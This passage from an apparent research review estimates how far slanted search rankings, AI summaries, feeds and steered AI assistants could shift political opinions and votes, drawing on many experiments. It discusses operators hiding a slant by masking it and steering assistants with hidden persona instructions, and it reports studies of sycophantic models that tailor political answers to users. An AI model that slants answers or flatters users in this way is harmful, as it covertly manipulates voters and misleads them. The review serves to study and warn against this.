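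A forced choice can make small leanings look large. Suppose 100 voters are evenly divided between Reed and Cole, and 20 of Cole's supporters are only one step to Cole's side of the midpoint. A slanted answer moves those 20 to one step on Reed's side and affects no one else. Reed's support rises from 50 to 70, a VMP of 40%, but the average preference moves only 0.4 steps, or 4 points out of 100.

Choices between candidates people barely know are especially easy to influence this way. Participants in the second experiment rated their familiarity with Gillard at 1.7 out of 10 and with Abbott at 2.2. Support for Gillard rose from 41% to 52% even among the 58 people in the control group, who saw a balanced list and no box. Their average on the scale moved by only about a quarter of a step, and neither change was statistically significant, but 11 percentage points is a large shift for a group that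 saw nothing slanted.

VMP measures something relevant because real elections also force a choice. The scale has a different weakness, which is that a large shift may not change a vote. Someone who moves from −5 to −1 would still vote for the same candidate. A forecast should use the scale to estimate how far opinions move, then separately estimate how many voters are close enough to the midpoint for that movement to change their vote.

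The results of the voice experiment also make more sense on the scale. By VMP, four masked answers worked better than six, although the set of six included five favourable answers and the set of four only three. On the scale, six worked better than four. If each unfavourable answer cancels one favourable answer, a net total of one favourable answer moved people 11 points, two moved them 15, four moved them 21 to 24, and six moved them 25. Repetition increased the effect, but the first answer alone produced over two-fifths of the effect of six.

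Masking seems worthwhile for an operator. With six answers, it cut the share of people who noticed the slant from 40.7% to 7.1% but reduced the movement on the scale by only 4 points.

Noticing the slant may also protect people better with single answers than with search rankings, where those who noticed it moved further towards the favoured candidate than those who didn't. After four unmasked answers, VMP was 21.7% among people who noticed the slant and 75.0% among the rest. The gap was similar for the answer box, at 12.5% against 44.4%. But after six unmasked answers the two groups barely differed, at 63.3% and 67.4%, so noticing the slant does not reliably protect people.

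The researchers think that people trust rankings out of habit, because search engines usually put the right answer to a factual question near the top. A single answer would not benefit from that habit. Epstein (2023) tested the habit explanation in an experiment appended to Senate testimony. Participants first did training searches designed to give them low or high trust in the ranking, and then saw slanted results. Among people who complied closely with the training, VMP was 17.1% in the low-trust group and 34.6% in the high-trust group. Among the others, it was 59.5% and 47.4%, the reverse of what the theory predicts. When everyone is combined, VMP calculated from the published vote shares is about 39% for low trust and 37% for high trust. The apparent benefit of lower trust may therefore come from sorting people by compliance after the training had begun.

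### AI summaries and featured snippets

A larger study with a stricter design found a figure similar to the one from the answer box. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 2,004 American adults. Each participant saw a mock results page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. The page listed 12 results in random order, of which four covered benefits, four covered harms and four were neutral. Most participants also saw a 100-word AI summary that covered only the benefits or only the harms. The control group saw the same results without a summary.

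Everything in the summaries also appeared in the results below them, so the summaries could influence people only by selecting and emphasising. On a scale from 1 to 6, people who saw a summary of benefits were still 0.38 points more favourable than the control group, and people who saw a summary of harms were 0.40 points less favourable. Each shift is equivalent to about 8 points on a scale from 0 to 100, with an effect size (d) of about 0.25.

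The effects were weaker on what people intended to do and on which policies they supported:

| Outcome | Effect of benefit summary (d) | Effect of harm summary (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the topic | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Intended behaviour | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Support for a policy | 0.04 | 0.23 |

All effects are in the direction of the summary, but the two smallest figures in the middle column are not statistically distinguishable from zero. Support for a policy, such as restricting sales of raw milk, is the outcome closest to a vote. A forecast that applied the attitude effect directly to votes on a ballot measure would probably be too high.

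Moving the summary from the middle of the page to the top made a small difference. It increased the effect of benefit summaries on attitudes by 0.10 and that of harm summaries by 0.17, and only the second increase was significant by itself. Position had no detectable effect on intentions or policy support. This fits the evidence from rankings that the content people read matters more than its position.

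People who were less familiar with a topic responded more to summaries of benefits, but familiarity made little difference to how summaries of harms affected attitudes. Trust in AI also strengthened some of the effects. But Xu and colleagues measured familiarity and trust after participants had seen the page, and reading a summary could change how familiar a topic feels or how much someone trusts AI.

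The participants could not click on any result, which may have given the summary more influence than it would have in a real search. A study of featured snippets, which are extracts from a single web page that a search engine highlights above the other results, provides a partial check. In *Investigating the Influence of Featured Snippets on User Attitudes*, Bink, Schwarz and colleagues (2023) showed 182 people, all with mild or neutral views, a snippet for or against school uniforms, intellectual property rights or the claim that obesity is a disease. The other results on the page were balanced, and participants could open all of them.

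Participants' views moved by an average of +0.55 after a supporting snippet and −0.28 after an opposing one, on a scale from −3 to +3. The gap between the two groups has an effect size of 0.70, but that compares opposite slants. Half the gap, about 7 points on a 100-point scale, is the better estimate for one slant. The links worked, but only 17.6% of participants clicked on any result, and about half of all clicks went to the snippet itself, which limits the benefit of being able to check the other side.

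The snippets also affected people's reasoning. Bink and colleagues sorted arguments into seven kinds, such as moral, economic and legal. Among 99 people who had not already used the snippet's kind of argument, 32% used it afterwards. The researchers compared this with a one-in-seven chance, which assumes that people are equally likely to think of each kind. Participants did more than copy the snippet. Many wrote about evidence they had not considered before, and some questioned the snippet's source.

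Three experiments by different teams, covering candidates, health questions and social issues, found that one slanted text above balanced results had an effect of about 9, 8 and 7 points out of 100. A forecast for a single slanted answer could reasonably start from these figures, before any reduction for conditions outside the laboratory. The answer box study also shows that the same shift can look more than twice as large when researchers count votes between two unfamiliar candidates.

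### Search suggestions

Search engines can also influence people before they reach any answer, through the suggestions that appear as they type. Epstein, Mohr and Martinez (2018), in *The Search Suggestion Effect (SSE)*, showed participants a search bar with one candidate's name in it and four suggestions underneath. Clicking a positive suggestion led to results favouring that candidate, and clicking a negative one led to results favouring the opponent. The experiment had 661 participants, including a control group that went straight to slanted results without seeing suggestions.

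| Suggestions shown | Change in support for the named candidate (VMP) |
|---|---|
| None | 37.1% |
| Four positive | 35.6% |
| Three positive, one negative | 1.8% |
| Four negative | −43.4% |

Positive suggestions added nothing to the effect of the slanted results. A single negative suggestion cancelled nearly all of it, because it drew more than 40% of the clicks. The suggestions worked by steering people to different pages, so these figures mostly measure the familiar effect of slanted results. But they show that an operator could favour a candidate by hiding negative suggestions about that person and leaving those about the opponent.

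Epstein and colleagues conclude that suggestions could turn an even split into 90 to 10. They add 35.6% and 43.4% to get a winning margin of 79 points. From an even start, though, a 35.6% rise gives about 68%, and a 43.4% fall gives about 28%. A 90–10 split would require the same voters to respond fully to both manipulations, one for each candidate, but each participant in this experiment saw suggestions for only one candidate.

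### AI-generated podcasts

An AI-generated podcast resembles an assistant's answer in that the listener gets a continuous account and cannot skip to a rival source. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From SERPs to Sound*, gave 483 Americans both a search page and a podcast on one of six topics, including abortion, gun control and the safety of mobile phone radiation. The page and podcast either leaned the same way or were both neutral. Half started with the search page and half with the podcast.

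About 41% of participants ended with the same attitude they started with, and 17% switched sides. Whether participants began with the podcast had no significant effect in the comparisons that measure attitude change. The researchers report that those who began with it changed their attitudes more (d = 0.10), but that figure reflects a difference in attitudes that existed before anyone had seen or heard anything.

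The more useful comparison is between slanted and neutral material. The table shows the published differences from the neutral groups, converted into average movement towards the favoured side in points out of 100. A negative number means people moved the other way.

| When people encountered it | Search page | Podcast |
|---|---|---|
| First | −4 | 9 |
| Second | −1 | 6 |

The podcast moved people in the intended direction in both positions, and the search page did so in neither. These figures are rough because each group had only about 80 people, and just two of the eight underlying comparisons were statistically significant. An earlier study that Wang and colleagues cite found no significant difference between search pages and podcasts.

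Still, the two formats were slanted in different ways, which could explain the pattern. Every search page had five results from each side, with only their order varied, and an AI overview of all ten. For the slanted podcasts, the researchers told the AI system to focus on sources from one side, and an operator could give an assistant the same instruction.

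## How much influence survives outside the laboratory

The search and answer-box experiments cannot show how much influence survives once people forget, choose their own reading and hear from other sources. The best way to measure that would be to change real users' search rankings during a campaign and then find out how they voted.

The research on feeds does not point to any field experiment on search and votes. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues review earlier work on both feeds and search in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), but the only evidence they cite for the influence of rankings on political beliefs is Epstein and Robertson's laboratory experiments of 2015. A field experiment may still exist, but it has not become part of this debate.

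A large platform could certainly run an experiment on how search results affect real votes. *Social influence and political mobilization* reports a 2010 experiment that randomised get-out-the-vote messages among 61 million Facebook users and matched 6 million of them to voter registration records. The messages directly increased turnout by about 60,000 people. But those records show only whether a person voted, so a search experiment would also have to ask people whom they voted for.

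The next best evidence comes from recommender systems, which pick posts or videos for each user. Researchers have tested these on real users for weeks at a time. Most of these tests changed what people saw much less than a slanted search ranking does, so a small effect in them does not necessarily mean that the laboratory estimates were too high.

### Unfamiliar candidates and familiar issues

Part of the gap between large and small effects already appears in laboratory experiments. In *The Video Manipulation Effect (VME)* (2024), Epstein and Flores adapted the search experiments to video, again biasing only the order of the videos. They built a YouTube simulator called DoodleTube with 40 videos about Scott Morrison and Bill Shorten, the same Australian candidates as in the voice-assistant experiment. Participants watched for 10 to 15 minutes, and the next video on the list played automatically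 unless they picked another. The researchers excluded anyone who rated their familiarity with Australian politics or with either candidate above 3 out of 10.

Among the 959 people in the first experiment, vote manipulation power (VMP) was 51.5%, a shift of about 26 percentage points if the vote starts evenly split. A second experiment with 491 people added a mask, two opposing videos near the top of the list. The share who noticed the slant fell from 33.0% to 14.6%, and VMP rose to 65.6%. The mask probably did not make the videos more persuasive, because preferences moved almost the same amount in both experiments, 1.95 and 1.97 steps on a ten-step scale. That is about 20 points out of 100, with an effect size (d) of 0.6 to 0.7.

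For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) also built an imitation of YouTube, but they chose subjects on which many Americans already have opinions. Their four experiments, one about gun control and three about the minimum wage, had 8,883 participants in all. In the first three experiments, participants watched an assigned video and then chose up to four more from lists of recommendations. For some participants, three of every four recommendations took the same side as the video they had just watched. The others got two from each side. The recommendations came from YouTube's own system, and the researchers adjusted the mix.

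The slanted recommendations changed what people watched but hardly changed their opinions. Liberals chose a mix with 6 percentage points more liberal videos, and conservatives chose a mix with 12 points fewer. The experiments could reliably detect shifts of 2 to 4 points on a 100-point scale of policy views, but nearly all the estimates were indistinguishable from zero. The two exceptions, both in the same experiment, were shifts of 3 and 5 points.

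The assigned first video had more influence than the recommendations. Among moderates who then got slanted recommendations, those who started with a conservative video ended up slightly more conservative than those who started with a liberal one. In the fourth experiment, participants watched a fixed series of videos instead of choosing their own. Moderates again moved modestly towards the side they watched, and it made no difference whether the videos became more extreme over the series.

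Both teams measured opinions immediately after a single session, so forgetting and outside news cannot explain why DoodleTube had so much more influence. Shorter exposure cannot explain it either, because the sessions in Liu and colleagues' study were longer, averaging 23 minutes. A stronger slant may be part of the reason, since DoodleTube sorted the whole list and people watched the suggested next video more than half the time. But the fixed series in Liu and colleagues' fourth experiment was also a strong treatment and had only a modest effect, so existing opinions are probably the bigger reason. The comparison is not exact, because one team asked about candidates and the other about policies.

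Liu and colleagues also describe another team's longer experiment on more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users. Nudges towards balanced news changed what these users watched but had no detectable effect on their attitudes.

### Seven weeks on X

The clearest sign that a feed can shift political opinions in daily life comes from an experiment on X, formerly Twitter. In 2023, X let users choose between two feeds. The chronological feed showed posts from accounts they followed, newest first, while the algorithmic feed reordered those posts and added others from accounts they didn't follow. Gauthier and colleagues ran the experiment without the company's help, randomly assigning active US users to one of the feeds and paying them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 85% said they had kept to the assigned feed always or most of the time.

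About three-quarters of the participants had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand. The results for switching the algorithm on therefore rest on the other 1,206 people, who had been using the chronological feed:

| Outcome after seven weeks | Stayed on chronological feed | Switched to algorithmic feed | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of Republican-associated priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | 4.7 |
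| Consider the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 5.5 |
| Hold a negative view of Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 7.4 |

The first row shows how far a typical person's priorities overlapped with issues Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime, so it does not mean that another 4.7% of people took up a Republican agenda.

Switching the algorithm on moved opinion 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21) on an index combining all the questions about policy and current events. Party loyalty and hostility towards the other party did not change. The researchers reported no effect on votes, so it is unclear from the experiment whether anyone would have acted on their new opinions.

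Switching the algorithm off had no such effect. Among the 3,759 people who began on the algorithmic feed, those who moved to the chronological one differed from those who stayed by only 0.02 standard deviations on the same index, which could easily be due to chance. If the algorithm pushes people to the right, one might expect them to drift back once it is switched off.

Gauthier and colleagues explain the asymmetry through the accounts people follow. Among people who switched the algorithm on, 11.7% followed at least one conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. By then, the chronological feeds of people who had spent the seven weeks with the algorithm would also have contained a higher share of posts from conservative accounts, by 9 percentage points. Long-standing users of the algorithmic feed had presumably found such accounts earlier,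 and they kept seeing them after the algorithm was off.

Another possible explanation is that people who had chosen the chronological feed respond differently because they were older, better educated and more interested in hard news. Reweighting the two groups to match on such characteristics did not remove the asymmetry, but the groups could still differ in ways the survey did not measure. The shift also seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to test this reliably.

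The slant was mild. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feed and 17.1% of the algorithmic one. The share of posts from news organisations changed more, falling from 26.7% to 11.3%. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, suggested in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) that the shift in opinion may be a by-product of promoting whatever engages people. An operator who wanted to favour one side could slant a feed much more heavily.

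An AI assistant does not usually have a list of followed accounts, but it could have a similar lasting effect if its answers led people to slanted sources they kept visiting. The X experiment cannot show how often that would happen.

### Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election

Academics working with Meta ran larger experiments on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US presidential election and found almost no change in political attitudes. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved consenting users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content, but their views on issues, feelings about the other party and political knowledge did not change significantly. This result is consistent with the one from X, because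 the Meta experiment only switched the algorithm off.

Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested a different change on 23,377 Facebook users. For half of them, the researchers moved posts from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's political leaning down the feed. The share of such posts fell from 53.7% to 36.2%. After up to three months, none of eight attitude measures had changed detectably, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 of zero.

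The remaining estimate, for vote choice and candidate evaluations, was less precise. It was 0.056 in the direction of greater loyalty to the user's own side. If like-minded posts had been sustaining that loyalty, one would expect a decrease instead.

These results rule out effects as large as DoodleTube's, but they do not contradict the effect found on X. The X estimate could be as low as 0.04 standard deviations, and the Facebook experiment could not have ruled out an effect that small on every outcome. The measures also differed. On X, opinions about current events changed but party loyalty did not, and several of the Facebook measures were about polarisation between the parties.

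The Facebook treatment was also weaker than it looks. Political posts made up about 7% of what the median user saw. At that rate, someone who views 267 items a day, the control group's average, would see roughly 18 political posts, about ten of them from like-minded sources. Cutting those ten by a third would remove about three posts a day. More of the replacement posts came from politically neutral sources than from the other side.

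Meta's researchers and their academic partners also tested the effect of leaving the platforms temporarily. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who were willing to deactivate their accounts. They paid a random 27% to stay away for the six weeks before election day and the rest for one week. The effects on polarisation, turnout and opinions of the candidates were close to zero.

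Leaving Facebook may have slightly reduced support for Trump. Nieman Lab quotes the estimate as a fall of 0.026 units in net votes. If a Trump vote counts as 1 and a Biden vote as −1, that is 2.6 percentage points off Trump's margin. The result missed the threshold for statistical significance the researchers set in advance to account for testing many outcomes. Even if the effect is real, it is the net effect of everything on Facebook, where posts for the two candidates compete. A platform that favoured one side throughout could have a larger effect.

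Political advertising is closer to a deliberate slant, because each advertisement supports one side. A Cato Institute research brief on Facebook and Instagram advertising in 2020 concludes that it had a minimal impact at most, with an extra $1,000 spent on a party's behalf yielding at most 30 net votes. But people can usually tell that an advertisement is meant to win their vote, and they may be less wary of a feed or an AI assistant's answer.

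### Criticism of the Meta experiments

The main published criticism of Guess and colleagues' experiment is that the control group's feed changed partway through. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's algorithm around the election, some of them to limit false claims of voter fraud. Using separate data from Meta, they estimate that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% in this period.

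The emergency changes matter most for the finding that the algorithmic feed showed people less untrustworthy content than the chronological one, because Facebook's ordinary algorithm might not have done so. It is less clear that the changes hid an effect on attitudes, although Bagchi and colleagues warn that the changes may have influenced other results as well. They are less of a problem for the experiment on like-minded sources, because both of its groups used the altered algorithm, but its results may still apply only to a feed that Meta had temporarily cleaned up.

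A second criticism came from Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin-Madison, whose job was to evaluate the collaboration. He concluded that Meta had "set the agenda" in ways that reduced the researchers' independence, but he still considered the studies rigorous and transparent, according to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023). Meta could not block publication, and the researchers registered their analysis plans in advance, so there is little reason to think the company suppressed an effect. Its influence over which questions the teams studied is harder to assess.

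The bigger limitation for predicting the effects of slant is that the Meta experiments removed material. Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded content for ethical reasons, and they acknowledge that increasing it might have a stronger effect. Participants had also been using Facebook for years. Any effect it had already had on their opinions was present in both groups, and a few months with a different feed might not undo it.

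### Hostile posts and feelings about the other party

In the summer of 2024, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues asked 1,256 users of X to install a browser extension that could reorder their feeds. They describe the results in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), which *Science* published in 2025. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic behaviour. After three days with no changes, the extension moved these posts down the feed for some people and added more of them for others for seven days.

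Afterwards, participants rated their warmth towards supporters of the other party from 0 to 100 degrees. People who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and people who had seen more were 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. Both confidence intervals only just exclude zero. If such ratings have a standard deviation of about 20, each effect is roughly 0.1 standard deviations. Three-quarters of participants said they had not noticed the extension affecting their experience.

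One treatment removed 91% of the hostile posts that people would otherwise have seen and the other increased them by only 23%, about 11 posts a day, yet the two effects were about the same size. The intervals are wide, so this may be a coincidence, but it is a reason not to assume that doubling a slant doubles its effect.

This experiment measured feelings towards the other party, which Gauthier and colleagues found unchanged after seven weeks. The two results are compatible, because Piccardi and colleagues picked out the posts most likely to cause hostility, while X's own algorithm promotes many other things. Piccardi and colleagues also recruited people whose feeds contained a fair amount of politics, and about a third of the posts participants saw were political. The experiment suggests that deliberately selected material can have a measurable effect within a week, but it does not show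 that the same selection would change anyone's vote.

### Where the gap comes from

The table compares the field and laboratory results. "Points" means percentage points of support in the search experiments and points on a 100-point scale in the others, so standardised effects are the safer comparison where they are available.

| Experiment | What people already thought | Duration | Size of the effect |
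|---|---|---|---|
| DoodleTube, Australian candidates | Almost nothing | 10–15 minutes | 20 points, d of 0.6 to 0.7 |
| Search rankings, US national sample | Very little | Up to 15 minutes | 18.6 points, d of 0.43 |
| Search rankings, India | Knew the candidates well | Up to 15 minutes | 3.6 points, d of 0.09 |
| Slanted video recommendations | Familiar issues | 23 minutes on average | Mostly none, at most 5 points |
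| X, algorithm switched on | Familiar issues | 7 weeks | d of 0.12, none on party loyalty |
| Facebook, fewer like-minded posts | Familiar parties and issues | Up to 3 months | d below 0.12, mostly below 0.03 |
| X, hostile posts moved | Familiar parties | 7 days | About 2 points |

The X effect is about a fifth of the DoodleTube effect, but this ratio is not a reliable measure of how much laboratory influence survives in daily life. The two experiments differ in what people already knew, how strong the slant was and how much other information reached them. No experiment has varied these three things separately, so any estimate of how much each contributes to the gap is an inference.

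Prior knowledge probably accounts for most of the drop in influence outside the laboratory. Search rankings had much less effect in India than in the US national sample, even though both experiments took place in an artificial setting and measured opinions immediately. Prior knowledge was probably not the only reason for that difference, but the same pattern appeared in the video experiments, where the effect was large for unknown foreign candidates and small or absent for gun control and the minimum wage.

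Weaker treatment explains much of the remaining difference between laboratory and field results, especially on Facebook. A sorted search page can determine most of what a person reads about a candidate, whereas the Facebook experiment removed a few political posts a day from a feed full of other things. This part of the discount on laboratory results should not carry over directly to a steered AI assistant, because somebody who asks it about an election may get an answer that favours one side from beginning to end. Many users will rarely ask such questions, but a forecast should count that only once, by lowering its estimate of how many voters the assistant reaches and not its estimate of how much each answer persuades.

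Competing information is the hardest part to measure. Participants in the feed experiments kept watching television and talking to friends, and Nyhan and colleagues list this among the likely reasons for their null result. The X experiment shows that a mild slant can have an effect despite such competition if it continues for weeks. These experiments provide little evidence about persistence, because the final surveys took place while the changed feed was still running or soon afterwards. Piccardi and colleagues found that hostile posts made people angrier and sadder while they were using the feed, but could not detect this in the survey after the experiment.

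For a national election between familiar candidates, the starting figure of about 4 percentage points from India already includes the reduction for prior knowledge, so it should not be divided by five again. It should still be reduced somewhat for competing information and forgetting. The field results of 0.03 and 0.12 standard deviations give a rough range of a little over 1 to about 5 percentage points in an evenly split population, using the same approximation that converts the search results. The higher figure comes from opinions on issues, which are easier to move than votes. A reasonable working estimate is 1 to 4 points among undecided people who regularly read the slanted material.

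For an obscure local race or ballot measure, the laboratory figure was 10 to 20 points, and no field experiment described here tested anything similar. Voters in such contests hear little from other sources, so competing information should reduce the effect less, but they can still forget what they read by the time they vote. Halving the laboratory figure gives 5 to 10 points, but this is a guess, and a field experiment on a real local race could easily show that it is too high or too low.

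## How a conversation differs from a page of results

A conversation with an assistant differs from a list of links or posts in at least eight ways that could change how much a slant persuades people. Researchers have measured few of these differences separately, so the evidence often shows whether to raise or lower the estimate from search studies, but not by how much.

### What the assistant writes and leaves out

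The most important difference is probably that an assistant writes the text, so it can leave one side out instead of only ranking it lower. This should raise the estimate of how much a strong slant would affect people's political views.

Experiments with agreeable chatbots also suggest that the selection of facts matters. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje et al., 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people on four political topics. Brief conversations with chatbots that supported users' existing views made users more extreme and more certain in those views. The researchers traced this effect to the chatbots' one-sided choice of facts. Praise and validation made the conversations more enjoyable but did not account for the change in attitudes.

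An assistant's answer has no competing results beside it, which should also raise the estimate, though probably not by much. Few participants in the featured-snippet experiment opened any result, so removing the other pages could not have affected most of them much.

*Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) argues that a single finished answer spares users the effort of comparing views. It proposes that chatbots show several voices side by side. The argument is based on a review of other research, and the paper calls for experiments to test it.

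Sources are less visible in an assistant's answer than on a results page, where a reader can see that a link leads to a party's website and discount it. A summary can also hide how divided its sources are. *First Impressions* (2026) describes a study in which AI summaries of polarised social media threads led people to think the threads were balanced. This should raise the estimate of assistants' influence somewhat, especially if people assume that the assistant is neutral. In a British survey by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, 62% of people who had used chatbots for political information considered them politically neutral (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025, *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*).

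### Questions, arguments and tailoring

Users can question an assistant and argue with it, which they can't do with a list of links. This could raise or lower the estimate of its influence. Somebody who asks what a candidate's critics say may get the opposing view, but a steered assistant can also answer each objection as it comes up. The search and feed experiments provide no evidence about which effect matters more. People who know little about a subject will probably raise fewer objections, so the chance to argue should protect them less.

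An assistant can also tailor its reply, choosing arguments about jobs for one user and about crime for another. This should raise the estimate of its influence. Search engines and feeds already adapt to their users, but they can only choose among existing pages and posts. Experiments with steered assistants are needed to test whether tailored arguments persuade people better than generic ones.

### Agreement with the user

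AI models tend to agree with their users, which is called sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng et al., 2026) found that when people ask for personal advice, models endorse their actions 49% more often than other people do. Sycophancy should weaken a model's political slant in conversations with users who disagree with that slant.

*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) used 450 policy dilemmas to test whether 13 models adjust their political answers to the user. Other models scored each answer from −10 for extreme left to +10 for extreme right. All 13 models shifted towards the position they associated with a description of the user, such as "Committed Conservatives", even when the user stated no opinion. Most also shifted towards a stated opinion, though Kimi K2.5 shifted away from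 it. The models that shifted most in response to identity tended to shift least in response to opinions.

Fu and colleagues then gave five of the models a political persona through the system prompt, as an operator might. The persona changed a model's initial answers but hardly affected how far a user could move them, so the two influences mostly added together.

Suppose hidden instructions move an assistant's answers 4 points to the right. A left-leaning user whose views pull the answers 3 points to the left will read answers 1 point to the right of normal, while a right-leaning user with an equally strong pull will read answers 7 points to the right. The slant is therefore weakest for users who disagree with it and strongest for those who already agree. Undecided users fall in between because they have no opinion for the assistant to echo, although it may still respond to what it knows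 about their background.

Sycophancy doesn't necessarily push people further apart. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), Conlon and Schwardmann had 1,500 people make decisions drawn from 30 tasks, including investing money, sharing it with others and supporting public policies. After participants said which way they were leaning, an ordinary chatbot gave them 63% more arguments for that leaning than against it. Yet people with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than without a chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann also asked 249 researchers for predictions, and 82% expected the chatbot to push people apart.

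Conlon and Schwardmann think that the chatbot's useful information outweighed its flattery. Instructing it to be more sycophantic weakened the convergence, but people still did not end up further apart than they did without a chatbot. They also point out that Rathje and colleagues found an effect on political attitudes only with chatbots instructed to agree or disagree, not with standard models. Ordinary sycophancy therefore seems unlikely to cancel a strong slant. It justifies reducing the predicted influence modestly for committed opponents and very little for undecided people.

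### Questions about facts

Users choose the topic of a conversation, and they often want facts or practical help rather than advice on whom to support. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that seeking information, writing and working with documents made up 89.5% of users' messages in political conversations with AI. An assistant has fewer opportunities to favour a candidate when it is helping someone with a tax form. This should lower the estimate of influence for a typical political conversation, but less so for one about a candidate's record, where the choice of facts can itself persuade.

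The study by Luettgau and colleagues is the most direct comparison of chatbots and search for learning about politics. They surveyed 2,499 eligible voters just after Britain's general election in July 2024. About 32% of chatbot users, or 13% of all eligible voters, had asked a chatbot about politics or current affairs in the previous four weeks. Because the question included current affairs, not all of these people were deciding how to vote. When asked which sources they had used to follow politics, only 9% named chatbots.

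The researchers then ran a randomised trial with 1,147 people. Each participant researched two of four topics: climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19. The other two served as a comparison. About half the participants used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral, and the rest used an internet search engine. Participants rated their agreement with true and false statements on a scale from 1 to 7 before and after their research. One true statement was that Britain's ten warmest years on record had all come since 2002, and one false statement was that most migrants to Britain struggle to speak English.

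Doing research made people slightly more likely to believe true statements and less likely to believe false ones. The gain was about the same with chatbots as with search, though chatbot users finished in 18 minutes on average, compared with 20 for search users. In the statistical model, the average gain was 0.26 and the difference between chatbots and search was 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13. The researchers had decided in advance to treat differences within 0.05 of zero as negligible. Because the interval extends beyond that range, the trial does not prove that the two methods are equivalent, and a difference of up to half the average gain is still possible.

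Chatbot users and search engine users showed a similar shift in opinion, moving somewhat towards progressive views on the topics they had researched, so a political lean specific to chatbots is unlikely to explain it. These results suggest that an unslanted assistant affects political knowledge and opinions much as ordinary search does, which makes search a reasonable starting point for the forecast.

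Two other experiments also found that unslanted chatbots help people learn. Taylor and Richey's *AI chatbots and political learning* found that Americans who used ChatGPT to research crime rates or vaccine safety learned more than people with no outside help, and about as much as people who used Google. Before the 2024 referendums, Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave California voters either a standard digital guide or a chatbot that drew on the official voter guide. The chatbot helped voters give better answers to detailed questions and made them less overconfident.

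Luettgau and colleagues ran a further trial with 1,711 people, which included versions of GPT-4o instructed to persuade or to flatter. Neither version had a detectable effect on knowledge or political beliefs beyond that of ordinary GPT-4o. The persuasive version could use only accurate information, so it is not very surprising that it did not reduce people's knowledge.

This trial's result for political beliefs cannot show that a steered assistant has no influence on opinions. The persuasive version argued for a randomly chosen side, and the published analysis does not appear to separate participants by which side that was. If half the participants moved left and half moved right by the same amount, the average would not change. The study of search rankings by Draws and colleagues had a similar problem.

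### Other assistants and other sources

People can consult several assistants. This should lower the estimate of political influence if only one company slants its answers, but it will not lower it much if several assistants share the same slant. There seems to be little evidence about how often voters compare assistants.

Assistants compete with other sources of political information. In the British survey, 54% of people had used television to follow politics in the previous four weeks, 36% had used social media and 29% had used internet search. The forecast's reduction for conditions outside the laboratory already covers this competition, so a further reduction would count it twice.

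### Noticing a slant and being warned about it

In the search experiments, people who noticed a slant often moved further towards the favoured candidate than people who did not. But a warning can make people harder for an assistant to persuade.

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested this in a preregistered experiment with 2,144 Americans in December 2025 and January 2026. Each participant held one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. GPT-4.1 then tried to talk them out of it over three rounds of conversation, with instructions to be persuasive but truthful. Beforehand, participants saw one of four messages:

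| Message | Fall in agreement with the belief, on a scale from 0 to 4 | Reduction in persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | – |
| General notice that AI may be biased | Similar to no message | None detected |
| ChatGPT's training data favour the other party | 0.93 | 23% |
| The same, plus the political ties of OpenAI's chief executive | 0.86 | 28% |

The 95% confidence interval for the 28% reduction runs from 16% to 40%. The strongest warning also cut the share of people who completely abandoned the belief from 34% to 22%. People who received this warning stayed engaged, writing and arguing more than the control group, and the researchers found little sign that they were more dismissive.

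The strongest warning could have reduced the chatbot's effect by more than 28%, because some people might have changed their answers without any persuasion. If such changes accounted for 0.30 of the 1.20-point fall, the chatbot's real effect was 0.90 points, and the warning's 0.34-point reduction was 38% of that.

A warning can reduce a chatbot's political influence without naming the side the chatbot will argue for. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Some participants were told that chatbots can have instructions to persuade or manipulate and may present information selectively. Across both experiments, warnings reduced opinion change by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 59%). Also telling people which side the chatbot would argue for made no detectable further difference.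 The warnings did not significantly reduce trust in AI as a whole.

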